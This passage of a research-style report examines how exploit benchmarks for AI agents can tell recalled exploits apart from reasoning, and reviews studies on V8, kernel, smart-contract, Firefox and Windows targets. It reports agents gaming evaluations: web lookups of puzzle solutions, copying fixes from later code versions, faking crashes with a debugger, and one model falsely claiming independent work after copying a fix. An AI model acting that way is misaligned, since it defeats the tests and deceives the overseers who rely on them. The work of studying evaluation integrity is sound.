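The first steps should also produce small effects. If identical runs vary as much as Pu and colleagues found, the number of successes on 100 bugs can easily shift by up to eight in either direction. Removing the CVE number would have to lower the success rate by more than about eight points to be distinguishable from chance, unless the tester used more bugs or ran each one several times.

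Repeating the steps on vulnerabilities from after the training cutoff would make the ambiguous steps easier to interpret. If removing the product name lowers an agent's score by 12 points on older vulnerabilities and by 2 points on newer ones of similar difficulty, then the name adds about 2 points for an agent that can't have read about the bug. The other 10 points probably come from something the model learned in training, either the exploit itself or other details about that bug.

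## Can a test exclude or detect a copied exploit?

A test can rule out an exploit that the model copies character for character and, with some effort, can block or catch attempts to look one up during the run. Excluding an exploit that the model remembers and adapts to the target is much harder. The comparisons in the previous sections depend on these safeguards. For example, if an agent can look up an exploit, a bug from after the training cutoff is no longer new to it.

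### Random targets

A model could memorise the right answer if it were the same in every run, so Lee and Brumley built a checker for their V8 benchmark that sets a new challenge each time. To test whether an exploit can read memory inside the V8 sandbox, the checker writes a random number to a random location, has the exploit read that location, and compares the result. To test for code execution, it generates a random name, and the exploit must rename the engine's main thread to match, which ordinary JavaScript cannot do. An exploit must pass three rounds, each with new values and a different memory layout.

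Lee and Brumley then ran an automatic audit on 615 runs. It found 429 submissions that contained a fixed memory address, and none of them earned credit. This shows that the checker rejects fixed addresses, but not how often agents recalled an exploit. In one place the paper connects these submissions with addresses taken from write-ups, but elsewhere it describes them as addresses that the agent had leaked or guessed. Its main example, 0x12345678, looks like a placeholder, which an agent could easily submit while working out an exploit for itself.

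The audit may also have left out Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which produced all 18 full exploits in the main comparison. The audit covered 615 runs, but nine models with three runs on each of 41 bugs make 1,107. The five models from companies other than Anthropic account for exactly 615 (5 × 41 × 3).

Jang and colleagues apply the same principle to kernels. In some tasks, the agent must make the kernel jump to a randomly chosen address. In others, it must read a random value the checker has placed in kernel memory, which changes whenever the virtual machine restarts. Jang and colleagues also tried to fool their Linux checkers with wrong answers and deliberate tricks. All 324 trials gave the expected result.

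Random values don't stop an agent from using a method it has memorized. Operating systems load programs at unpredictable addresses, so a good published exploit already finds the addresses it needs while it runs. Suppose an agent has memorized a V8 exploit that includes a function for finding the address of any object. The agent only has to connect that function to the checker, following instructions in the prompt. When the checker supplies a new object, the function returns its address and the agent passes.

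Adapting a remembered exploit takes more work when the test requires a different result. Published kernel exploits usually aim for full control of the machine, whereas Jang and colleagues ask for one particular primitive. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 complete exploits, its results were mixed, which suggests that adapting them is not trivial. Success on such a task therefore shows at least some ability to rework an exploit, even if the model remembered the original.

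Lee and Brumley do not claim to have ruled out memorisation. Their description of agents working from the patch is only limited evidence against it, because it concerns runs that built primitives inside the V8 sandbox. An agent could build those primitives by reasoning and still depend on memory for the rest of the attack.

### Renaming and rewriting the program

A tester can also change the program so that the model no longer recognises it, either by renaming variables and functions or by restructuring the code without changing what it does. If the agent then does worse, it may have been relying on memory.

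Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, tested this on a simpler task, predicting a short program's output. They replaced the names in each program with plain placeholders such as "var1", strings of lookalike characters, or words that suggested the wrong purpose. The table shows how often four models predicted the output correctly on 96 competition programs.

| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Lookalike names | Misleading names |
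|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 75.5% | 68.7% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3% | 94.5% | 88.4% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3% | 98.6% | 91.8% | 97.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2% | 65.3% | 56.4% | 75.5% |

All four models did worst with the lookalike names, which are hard to tell apart even for a model that is working through the code. Failure to recognise the programs probably doesn't explain the whole drop in performance. All three kinds of new name hide the originals, so that failure alone should have lowered performance by about the same amount for each.

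Le and colleagues also tested for memory more directly by giving the programs new inputs that should produce different outputs and counting how often a model answered with the old output. GPT-4o did this 13 times with the original names, 5 times with lookalike names and twice with misleading ones. Llama 4 Maverick's counts were 9, 5 and 3. The original names evidently made these two models more likely to repeat memorized answers.

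But the loss of recall did not match the loss of accuracy. Misleading names removed most of GPT-4o's old answers but lowered its accuracy by less than one point, while lookalike names removed fewer old answers and lowered its accuracy by 14 points. A drop in accuracy after renaming is therefore a poor measure of how much a model had remembered. Old answers to new questions are a better sign, because a model that works from the new input is unlikely to give them. An exploit test could check for this by changing the program so that the published attack fails but another one works, then seeing whether the agent still tries the published attack.

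Rewriting code also makes models worse at finding vulnerabilities. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to find the flaw in small test programs and explain its cause. They then renamed variables, added code that did nothing and made other changes that left the flaw intact. The average F1 score, which penalises both missed flaws and false alarms, fell from 53 to 27. When the prompt named the type of flaw to look for, the drop was 14.5 points. The hint's large effect is easier to explain if the models had trouble reading the rewritten code than if they had relied on memory of the original programs.

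Renaming alone had a weaker and less consistent effect in *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025). On Python code, it lowered GPT-4o's detection rate from 27% to 20% but raised Qwen2.5-14B's from 14% to 21%. Heavier changes hid far more flaws. The most effective one replaced the program's logic with instructions for a small made-up processor, and it hid flaws in C and C++ code about 80% of the time. Such a large effect mostly shows that the new code is very hard to read.

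These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer agents may depend less on names. GPT-5.6, for instance, did well in Wijayadi and colleagues' tests on compiled programs without function or variable names.

These methods are all hard to apply to a large real program. Lu and colleagues used small artificial programs because real vulnerabilities often involve many functions and complicated build requirements, so automatic rewriting could change the flaw. Even with 100 small programs, two people had to check every rewritten version, and five needed correction. Li and colleagues left out files of more than 500 lines, and V8 has millions of lines.

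Restructuring the code can also move objects in memory, which may make a bug easier or impossible to exploit. To be sure that the altered task is still possible, someone would have to exploit the bug first. Even if a tester changes the names, a model can still recognise the fixed set of functions that the Linux kernel offers other programs, and the tester can't change those without breaking the programs that use them.

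### Changing the build

Compiling the same code with different settings is much easier. Pu and colleagues built their kernels with the settings that Google's syzbot uses, which include a tool that reports memory errors as soon as they occur. These settings should break most complete exploits for the original kernel, because the later steps of those exploits need the kernel to keep running after the first error. But the agents only had to produce a trigger, and the settings do little to stop a remembered trigger from working.

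Wang and colleagues first ran *ExploitGym* with the usual protections off, then repeated the solved tasks with the protections on. GPT-5.5 succeeded again on 8 of the 22 kernel tasks it had solved, and Mythos Preview on 3 of 12. If the models had been replaying exploits written for kernels with these protections, we might expect more of those exploits to work.

This is weak evidence against recall, though. One of the kernel protections restricts ordinary users' access to parts of the kernel, which can make some bugs unreachable. Chance also matters when agents get only one more attempt at each task. And the models could have remembered the first half of an exploit without the steps that get past the defences.

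### Preventing lookups

An agent can also find a solution during the run. CAISI calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a task with information that the tester did not mean it to have. CAISI reviewed older test logs and reported in late 2025 that GPT-5 had used online write-ups to solve capture-the-flag puzzles in three cases, and o3 in one.

A newer version of the software can also reveal the answer. CAISI found two cases in which o3, asked to fix a bug in a software library, downloaded a later version and read how the developers had fixed it. Doing the same would help an agent in an exploit test that withholds the patch, because the difference between the two versions shows where the flaw is.

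An agent without internet access can still find material to copy in the test environment. A copy of the program's repository may include later changes, and Claude Opus 4 looked at some of these during CAISI's tests, though none contained the official fix. In another test, CAISI accidentally left a solution in a configuration file, and agents found it.

The kernel studies therefore restrict what the agent can reach. Jang and colleagues disable the agent's own web search, command line and file editing, and provide a limited set of tools instead. Pu and colleagues block the internet and supply the kernel as it was one change before the fix. In four runs, their agents still faked crashes by using the debugger to change the kernel's memory or call its functions. The researchers counted these runs as failures.

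### What happens when lookups are possible

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), an audit by the security company Dreadnode, shows how much agents look things up when they can. The researchers gave 22 models web search and the same 23 puzzles from Cybench, a collection of past capture-the-flag challenges. They ran each puzzle with no rule against cheating, with a simple rule, and with a detailed rule that threatened automatic failure. They then audited all 1,518 transcripts using a language model, a search for suspicious commands and human review.

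| Rule in the prompt | Puzzles passed | Passes with cheating | Passes without cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 210 | 78 (37.1%) | 132 |
| Simple rule | 204 | 30 (14.7%) | 174 |
| Detailed rule with threat | 185 | 11 (5.9%) | 174 |

The middle row covers 21 models because one model barely attempted the puzzles in that condition. Without a rule, all but one of the 22 models cheated at least once, almost always by searching the web. Some also looked for the answer in the test's own files, and seven models began doing so only under the strictest rule. So a prompt can discourage cheating, but it doesn't prevent it as reliably as removing the opportunity does.

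The 37.1% is the share of successes that involved cheating. The share that depended on it may be smaller, because Kouremetis and colleagues counted a search that named the contest or asked for a solution even if it turned up nothing useful. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 puzzles without a rule and cheated on 11 of them. With the simple rule it passed 20 and cheated on none, so it apparently didn't need to look up most of the answers.

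Some of the "clean" passes may still be remembered solutions, however. The puzzles come from contests held between 2022 and 2024, and many Cybench puzzles have public write-ups that could have been in the training data. A rule against searching doesn't prevent recall, and the audit had no category for it. The percentages also don't apply to exploit tests that block the web, since these were puzzles and nearly all the cheating was online.

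### Looking for recall in transcripts

Lookups are easier to detect than recall because the test records actions such as searches and downloads. Recall happens inside the model and shows up in the record only if the agent writes something that reveals it. Reviewers can miss even lookups. Kouremetis and colleagues used a language model as a first reviewer, but it often overlooked signs of cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, so they added the other checks.

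Memory sometimes leaves traces in what a model writes. *Recall, not reasoning* (2026), by Compagna, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, describes an audit of agents that had to write security fixes for open-source programs. The audit confirmed 182 cases of cheating, and in 137 of them the model had apparently remembered the official fix. Some of the model's fixes in these cases reproduced comments hundreds of characters long, word for word. Others contained the original developer's typos or a CVE number that the task did not mention.

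Another case shows why a reviewer should not rely on the agent's own account. Claude Opus 4.8 found a corrected copy of a library in the test environment and copied the relevant function exactly, including a comment. It then wrote that the copy confirmed what it had already worked out on its own. Compagna found no earlier draft or idea in the transcript to support this.

The same approach would probably catch fewer remembered exploits. A tester can compare a fix with the official one, but a bug may have several public exploits or none that the tester knows of. An agent that adapts an exploit to a new build and a random target will also change much of its text. The 137 cases are best seen as the most obvious instances of recall, because the audit could easily have missed fixes that a model remembered but rewrote.

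Similar text can also wrongly suggest copying. V8 exploits commonly use the name "addrof" for the function that finds an object's address, and so does Lee and Brumley's checker, so finding that name in an agent's code doesn't show that the agent copied an exploit. A match is evidence of copying only if it is too specific to be a coincidence or a convention, such as an odd constant or a spelling mistake.

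### A second agent as judge

In *ExploitGym*, a second agent reviews each captured flag and is supposed to reject runs that used a different bug or reproduced a known public exploit. This review reduced GPT-5.5's 210 captured flags to 120 credited successes, and Mythos Preview's 226 to 157.

The rejected runs that Wang and colleagues describe all used a different bug from the intended one, often a more useful flaw that the agent found nearby while studying the first. They add that agents may already know of other vulnerabilities in old versions of software. Rejecting these runs therefore keeps some possible recall out of the score, even when the judge doesn't detect it.

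To test the judge, two of the researchers labelled 59 successful runs by hand and set aside one they were both unsure about. A judge running GPT-5.5 agreed with them on all the other 58, and one running Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56. Both times the Claude judge was wrong, it accepted a run that had used the wrong bug. In the main results, two judges scored each run and humans settled any disagreement. The exceptions were the Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview runs, which only the Claude judge scored.

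But the researchers labelled only whether each exploit triggered the intended bug, so a remembered exploit for the right bug would count as a "yes". The validation therefore shows that the judges are good at spotting when an exploit triggers the wrong bug, but it didn't test whether they can spot a copied exploit. To do that, a judge would need to know what the public exploits look like. The judges received the transcript, the agent's exploit files, the PoC and the description, so they would have had to recognise a public exploit from their own training.

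### Is a quick success a sign of recall?

The kernel study by Pu and colleagues suggests that quick success is an unreliable sign of recall. Six of the study's 16 first-try successes were on bugs patched after the cutoff, so at least those six were not recall if the cutoff date is right.

"First try" can also be misleading, because it counts only the PoCs that the agent compiled and loaded into the test machine. The agent may have spent a long time reading the kernel's source code before compiling one. It would be more suspicious if an agent produced a complicated exploit almost at once, without first examining the relevant code.

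## Have AI companies and outside evaluators used these designs?

AI companies and outside evaluators have mostly tried to keep recall out of their tests instead of measuring it. Anthropic and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, have tested agents on targets newer than the model's training data. Only a smart-contract test that Anthropic published also includes results on older targets, so readers can compare performance on targets from before and after the training cutoff. US and UK government evaluators have published a single total per model on known V8 bugs. None of these studies separates bugs with a public exploit from those without one.

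### Smart contracts before and after the cutoff

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold and move money, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in one can often steal from it. Xiao, Killian and colleagues built the benchmark SCONE-bench from 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Each agent received the source code and a simulated copy of the blockchain, but no description of the flaw. It had an hour to find a flaw and write a script that used it to make money.

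With ten models and eight attempts per contract, at least one model succeeded on 207 of the 405 contracts (51.1%). To control for contamination, the researchers also reported results for the 34 contracts that were attacked after the models' knowledge cutoffs, which they put at 1 June 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1 March 2025 for the others. Agents exploited 19 of these (55.9%).

Excluding the newer contracts, the agents succeeded on 188 of the 371 older ones, or 50.7%. They did 5 percentage points better on the newer contracts, with a 95% interval from 12 points worse to 23 points better. Even if they did 12 points worse, only about a quarter of their success on older contracts would depend on the contracts' age, compared with 44% in the kernel study by Pu and colleagues.

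This result is also better evidence about exploits than the kernel study's, because the agents had to complete an attack and not just cause a crash. The contracts come from DefiHackLabs, a public collection that records past attacks as scripts anyone can run, so the models could have memorised complete solutions for the older contracts.

The comparison is still rough. A contract counts as exploited if any of the ten models exploited it, so the totals could hide a drop in one model's performance that another model made up for. And without a description, an agent that had memorised an attack would first have to recognise the contract from its code.

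Xiao and colleagues put more weight on the money stolen in simulation than on the success rate, since attackers care about money. That measure would be misleading in a comparison across the cutoff because it depends mainly on how much each contract happened to hold. The average amount stolen per exploited contract was about $2.7 million across the whole benchmark but only $240,000 after the cutoff, and two contracts account for 92% of the post-cutoff total. Attackers hit one of them, WebKeyDAO, in March 2025, so a one-month error in the cutoff date could move it to the other side.

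The researchers thought even the later contracts might be contaminated, because attacks on smart contracts are public. They therefore ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaw. Both agents found two new vulnerabilities, worth $3,694 in total. A real attacker exploited one of them four days after its discovery. The models had no published exploit to remember, but the two finds don't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many of the 2,849 contracts have a flaw.

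*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) later used an updated version with 12 attacks reported after 1 January 2026, the latest cutoff among the models tested. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 within eight attempts. With so few contracts, its true success rate could be as low as about 74%. The paper gives no figure for older contracts, but a model that succeeds on every new one has little room to do better on old ones.

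### Anthropic's tests on Firefox and Windows

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview includes an exploit test on Firefox 147. According to *Firefox 147*, an online summary of that part of the card, the agent worked with the browser's JavaScript engine without the process sandbox that normally surrounds it, and had to copy a secret that it could reach only by running its own code. In 250 runs, five for each of 50 crash categories, Mythos Preview achieved full code execution 72.4% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 0.8% of the time.

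The card also gives results with the top two bugs removed. These show whether a few bugs account for much of the score, but they don't test whether the model recalled an exploit. The dates are better evidence on recall. Firefox 148 came out on 24 February 2026, almost two months after the latest cutoff that Cheng and colleagues give for Anthropic's models, so the training data probably contained no exploit for a bug still unfixed in Firefox 147.

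Anthropic had another reason to look for new targets. Mythos Preview saturated nearly all existing cyber benchmarks, according to *Section 3*, another summary of the same card. Anthropic reported that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. The oldest it found was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A model may well have read that code many times in training, but it would not have read an exploit for a flaw nobody knew about.

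Xiao also led *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on 18 recent fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine and 21 to the Windows kernel. For Firefox, the agent received the code change, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and builds from before and after the fix. The researchers withheld the advisory, the bug ticket and the original reporter's PoC, and blocked internet access. They also removed the developer's test for the bug from the patch, whereas Lee and Brumley had left such tests in for V8.

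Windows is closed-source, so the agent worked from compiled programs. It received the kernel files from before and after the patch, a reconstruction of the code, a list of the functions that had changed, and Microsoft's short advisory. To succeed, an exploit had to give an ordinary user full control of the system.

| Model | Firefox PoCs | Firefox exploits | Windows PoCs | Windows exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
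| Mythos Preview | 14/18 | 8/18 | 18/21 | 8/21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11/18 | 2/18 | 15/21 | 0/21 |

The Windows bugs date from January and February 2026, which Xiao and colleagues place after the knowledge cutoff of every model they tested. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of those models, has training data up to January 2026, according to Anthropic's models overview, so its training data may have included some of the January bugs. This hardly affects the main result, because only Mythos Preview produced any Windows exploits.

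They do not describe the Firefox bugs as newer than the cutoff, but most of them probably are. Fifteen of the 18 fixes shipped on 24 February and the other three on 24 March. Fixes appeared in the public code a median of 19 days before release, so at least half became public in February or March.

These tests show that Mythos Preview can write exploits it has almost certainly never seen. Neither test includes older bugs, so the results don't measure how much memory helps the model exploit them.

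### Epoch AI's patch-gap study

Epoch went further by using fixes that users had not yet received. Mozilla puts security fixes into Firefox's public source code, described as ordinary improvements, before it ships them to users. Security researchers call this delay the patch gap. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, could use the patch gap to attack the current version of Firefox.

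Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* that the agent received the Firefox version in question, a few simple tools and all the information that was public by that version's release date. The researchers told it to look for fixes that were missing from the stable release and gave it no further help. It had to work out which changes fixed security flaws, decide which flaws to attack, and build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, with no action from the visitor beyond opening the page.

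GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October 2026: 156.0, 156.0.1, 157.0, 157.0.1, 158.0 and 158.0.1. Each attempt could last up to 48 hours, and the fastest success took about 12. A successful attack cost around $1,000 in computing per version. The Firefox work cost more than $100,000 in total, because the researchers also had to build a realistic offline environment and run preliminary tests.

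An unshipped fix did not always give the agent enough to complete an attack. In one attempt, the agent used a memory bug to read and change memory inside the browser, but Firefox's other protections still kept it from the file. The agent diagnosed crashes, dropped approaches that failed and added stages until the attack worked. All the attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second flaw that nobody had published, and Cornelißen reports that the model rediscovered it in every attempt. Epoch reported this flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October.

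Similar attacks on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues do not consider this strong evidence that such attacks can't work, because better prompts or a stronger model might succeed.

### What a new fix gives away

This design limits recall in two ways. First, Z.ai released GLM 5.3 in August, so the model cannot have been trained on a fix that Mozilla wrote in September or October. Some fixes used against the earliest version may have been in the public code since August, but these are probably still newer than the training data. In an ordinary cutoff comparison, the tester has to trust the developer's stated cutoff, whereas here the tester can rely mostly on the release date.

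Second, people rarely publish an exploit before users have the fix, so even if some very recent text got into the training data, it would be unlikely to include a solution.

But the patch is a strong hint, because it shows which file and function contained the flaw and often what was wrong. If the new code checks the length of an input, for example, the old code probably accepted inputs that were too long. A test added with the fix may even be a working PoC. Epoch's agent first had to pick out the security fixes from the other changes, while Xiao and colleagues gave their agents one fix at a time.

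The patch normally contains much less about the later stages, such as how to gain control of memory or get past the browser's protections, and there was no published exploit to learn them from. A success is therefore good evidence of exploit reasoning, although the agent may have used general techniques it learned from older browser exploits. The agent's use of a second flaw in the Firefox attacks is even stronger evidence, because it had no patch showing where that flaw was.

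Less was also tested than six successes out of six suggests, because the latest attacks all relied on the same second flaw, and 158.0.1 may have lacked some of the same unshipped fixes as 158.0. The agent could also choose the fix that was easiest to turn into an attack. The results show that GLM 5.3 could find at least one way into each version, but not what share of bugs it can exploit. The Anthropic study does report such a share, with Mythos Preview exploiting 8 of 18 on Firefox.

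### What OpenAI reports

OpenAI has used CVE-Bench without the vulnerability description. *CyberEvolver* lists a 90% zero-day score for GPT-5.3-Codex. Wizwand's *Cybersecurity vulnerability remediation on CVE-Bench 1.0*, a page that collects published scores, attributes that score to the model's system card and lists it as a pass@1 result. To measure what the description contributes, OpenAI would also need a run that includes it.

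The zero-day setting fits how OpenAI defines dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out when a model needs stronger safeguards, rates a model's cyber capability "High" if it can develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or meaningfully assist with complex and stealthy intrusions. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI's Astra Becomes First Model to Cross Critical Cybersecurity Threshold* reports that a model reaches the next level, "Critical", if it can find and exploit zero-days across many well-defended systems, or carry out a complete attack on a hardened target from a high-level instruction. A recalled exploit cannot meet the zero-day part of either definition, but it could help a model meet the other part.

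Companies also tend to report benchmark totals alongside newly discovered flaws. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers' requests far less often* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on ExploitGym than two other OpenAI models. OpenAI's researchers had also used the model to find two previously unknown flaws in V8. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai published an ExploitBench comparison for GLM-5.3 and claimed that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws.

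The new flaws don't tell us how much recall contributed to the benchmark score, which may come from quite different targets.

### Government evaluators

The US evaluator CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) have used ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley's V8 benchmark, in two assessments of Chinese models. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the possible points and Mythos Preview earned 57.2%. CAISI describes the 41 bugs as recent because they date from after 2023, but a model released in 2026 could have been trained on descriptions of many of them, such as Paul's 2024 write-up of CVE-2024-2887.

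CAISI does address contamination in software engineering. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test that CAISI created and calls "uncontaminated". PortBench requires a model to rewrite a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 may have done better on the public benchmarks because its training data included similar material, or because PortBench requires a different skill.

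UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also reports one ExploitBench score per model and doesn't discuss training cutoffs. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The evaluators estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber capability from this benchmark alone, so any recall of V8 exploits would have raised the estimate.

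In this case, recall evidently didn't help much. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, long after people had published exploits for some of these bugs, so write-ups were available to train on. It still did not achieve code execution on any of the 41, while the most capable models did so on 20 on average.

The two institutes also placed Kimi K3 in a simulated company network, where an attack takes 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, while the strongest US models reached step 28.5. UK AISI has its own suite of 95 narrower tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Tasks that evaluators build are harder to memorise if the solutions stay private, though an attack on a simulated network may still use well-known techniques.

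### When the model remembers the original code

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, has checked transcripts for signs that a model was recalling code from memory. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which the company's researchers put new vulnerabilities into open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. They then reviewed transcripts with the help of an AI agent. Code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs they examined.

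A model that remembers the original code can compare it with the altered copy, much as an attacker compares a program before and after a patch. This isn't exploit recall, because no exploit for the new flaws existed. But memory can still help the model find a new bug in familiar software, even without internet access.

In some runs, the remembered code gave the model an early clue, while in others it only supported a finding the model had already made, so the 80% does not measure the share of successes that depended on memory. The test covered finding flaws but not exploiting them.

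In separate tests, Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory. The model repeatedly reproduced memorized code word for word anyway and used it to reach correct answers, so testers can't rely on a prompt instruction to prevent recall.

Irregular also uses its own targets. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multistage attack scenarios at least once. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 7 of 11 such scenarios and solved 19 of 197 challenges in the company's FrontierCyber suite. GPT-5.6 Sol also found and exploited serious zero-days in several real systems.

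### Common and rare designs

The table compares the tests for which the targets and the information given to the agent are clearest.

| Test | Targets | Information about the flaw | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCONE-bench, Xiao and colleagues | 405 exploited contracts | None | Total, and separate figures after the cutoff |
| Updated SCONE-bench, Cheng and colleagues | 12 contracts from after the cutoff | None | Total |
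| Firefox, Xiao and colleagues | 18 recent fixes | Patch, without the developer's test | Totals for PoCs and exploits |
| Windows, Xiao and colleagues | 21 bugs from after the cutoff | Changes to the compiled program, and advisory | Totals for PoCs and exploits |
| Patch gap, Ament and colleagues | Six Firefox versions | Fixes not yet shipped, among other changes | Success for each version |
| ExploitBench, CAISI and UK AISI and CAISI | 41 V8 bugs | Patch | Total score |

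Testing on new targets and withholding the description are both common. But no test in the table runs the same tasks with and without a description, so none is a description ablation. SCONE-bench comes closest to a public-exploit comparison, because it includes both old contracts with public exploits and 2,849 new contracts without them. However, the agents' success rates on the two sets can't be compared, because most of the new contracts may have no flaw to exploit.

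Testers who report only a total either rely on other safeguards or don't discuss contamination. Cheng and colleagues, for example, point to ExploitBench's changing memory layouts and to the unpublished technique that Mythos Preview used for CVE-2023-6702. Both are relevant, but the changing layouts address only copied numbers, and the unpublished technique is evidence about only one bug.

### Why few testers split their results

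The best excuse for not using these designs is that the task sets are small. Mythos Preview exploited 8 of 21 Windows bugs. If Xiao and colleagues had added 21 older bugs, the success rates on the two sets would have had to differ by about 42 percentage points for them to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They ran three models 50 times on each of the 18 Firefox fixes, a total of 2,700 runs, but repeated runs on the same bugs cannot make up for having few bugs.

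Cost is a weaker excuse, at least for a large company. All the Windows exploit attempts with Mythos Preview cost $15,700, and a similar number of attempts on older bugs should not cost far more. Preparing the targets can be expensive, as Epoch found, but a tester who already has a benchmark such as ExploitBench only needs to look up when each bug and exploit became public. Outside evaluators may also have limited access to a model. For example, UK AISI and CAISI ran only selected tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted.

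Secrecy is harder to avoid, because publishing tasks lets other researchers check them but also lets developers train on them, intentionally or not. Publishing exploits for new bugs can also put users at risk. Xiao and colleagues used only Firefox fixes that had been public for at least 90 days, which protects users but gives the fixes more time to enter the next model's training data.

Splits will become less useful as models approach perfect scores. The blog post *a year to fix security* reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 100% on ExploitBench. That model will show no gap between groups of bugs, however an evaluator divides the 41 in the benchmark.

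Finally, a tester may not care whether an exploit came from memory, because recalled exploits can also do damage. Xiao and colleagues note that known but unpatched flaws cause a large share of real-world harm, especially in industrial and medical devices that are slow to receive updates. The 2017 WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft released the patch. An agent that recalls an exploit, adapts it to the target and runs it could let someone without expertise attack such systems.

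The total success rate is a reasonable measure of risk for those systems, but a poor guide to the first hours after a patch, when there is usually no public exploit to remember. A vendor deciding whether to ship updates weekly or daily needs to know how often an agent can write a new exploit in those hours, and a total that includes remembered exploits could overstate that rate.

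## How could one study separate recall from reasoning?

A single study could combine all three comparisons by sorting vulnerabilities by date and by whether a public exploit exists, then testing agents on each one with and without its description. If the agents' advantage on vulnerabilities with public exploits is larger before the training cutoff than after it, the difference is an estimate of what recall adds. Measuring a modest effect this way takes thousands of vulnerabilities, but a tester could use far fewer by running models with different cutoffs on the same ones.

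### The experiment only a developer can run

The cleanest test would be a randomised trial. A developer would pick half of a set of published exploits at random, train one copy of a model with them and another without them, and compare how often the two copies exploit the bugs. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) describes the inclusion of a text in training data as the treatment. Random selection matters because texts chosen by date or popularity may differ from the rest in other ways.

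*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) did something similar with the language model OLMo 2. It trained one copy with real documents added during a middle stage of training, and an otherwise identical copy without them. About 89% of the measured effect remained after the later training that turns a model into an assistant, so a developer might not have to train two models from scratch. However, the study looked for statistical traces of the documents, and a model could show such traces without being able to use an exploit it had read about.

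Outside testers can't retrain a commercial model. They have to work with bugs and exploits that already exist.

### Four groups of bugs, each run twice

The tester sorts the bugs into four groups by whether they were disclosed before or after the cutoff and whether they have a public exploit. For older bugs with a public exploit, the exploit must also have come out before the cutoff. The agent then tries to exploit each bug with and without the description, which gives eight success rates.

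The table shows what to expect from two imaginary agents, one that only reasons and one that only recalls. It assumes that bugs with public exploits are easier than those without, and that newer bugs are as hard as older ones.

| Group of bugs | Reasoning, with description | Reasoning, without | Recall, with description | Recall, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before cutoff, public exploit | High | Medium | High | Depends on whether the agent recognises the bug from the code |
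| Before cutoff, no public exploit | Medium | Low | Zero | Zero |
| After cutoff, public exploit | High | Medium | Zero | Zero |
| After cutoff, no public exploit | Medium | Low | Zero | Zero |

A real agent probably uses both recall and reasoning. It can succeed through recall only on the older bugs with public exploits, because it had no exploit to remember for the other three groups.

### Difference-in-differences

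Economists often compare two differences when they can't run an experiment, and call the method difference-in-differences. Here, the tester takes the advantage that goes with a public exploit before the cutoff and subtracts the same advantage after it:

estimate = (B₁ − B₀) − (A₁ − A₀)

B₁ and B₀ are the success rates on older bugs with and without a public exploit, and A₁ and A₀ are the corresponding rates on newer bugs. The numbers in this example are invented.

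| Invented success rates | Public exploit | No public exploit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before cutoff | 60% | 35% | 25 points |
| After cutoff | 50% | 33% | 17 points |

The estimate is 25 − 17 = 8 points. Comparing older bugs with and without public exploits would have shown a 25-point gap, but 17 of those points also appear on bugs whose exploits can't have been in the model's training data. Comparing bugs with public exploits before and after the cutoff would have shown a 10-point drop, but success on bugs without them also fell by 2 points, perhaps because the newer code was less familiar. If the estimate is right, recall accounts for 8 points of the agent's 60% success rate on older bugs with public exploits, or about one in eight of those successes.

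The tester then repeats the calculation for the runs without a description. If the estimate falls to 3 points, the other 5 points depend on the description, either because it prompted the model to recall an exploit or because the agent never found the bug without the description and so couldn't use the exploit it remembered.

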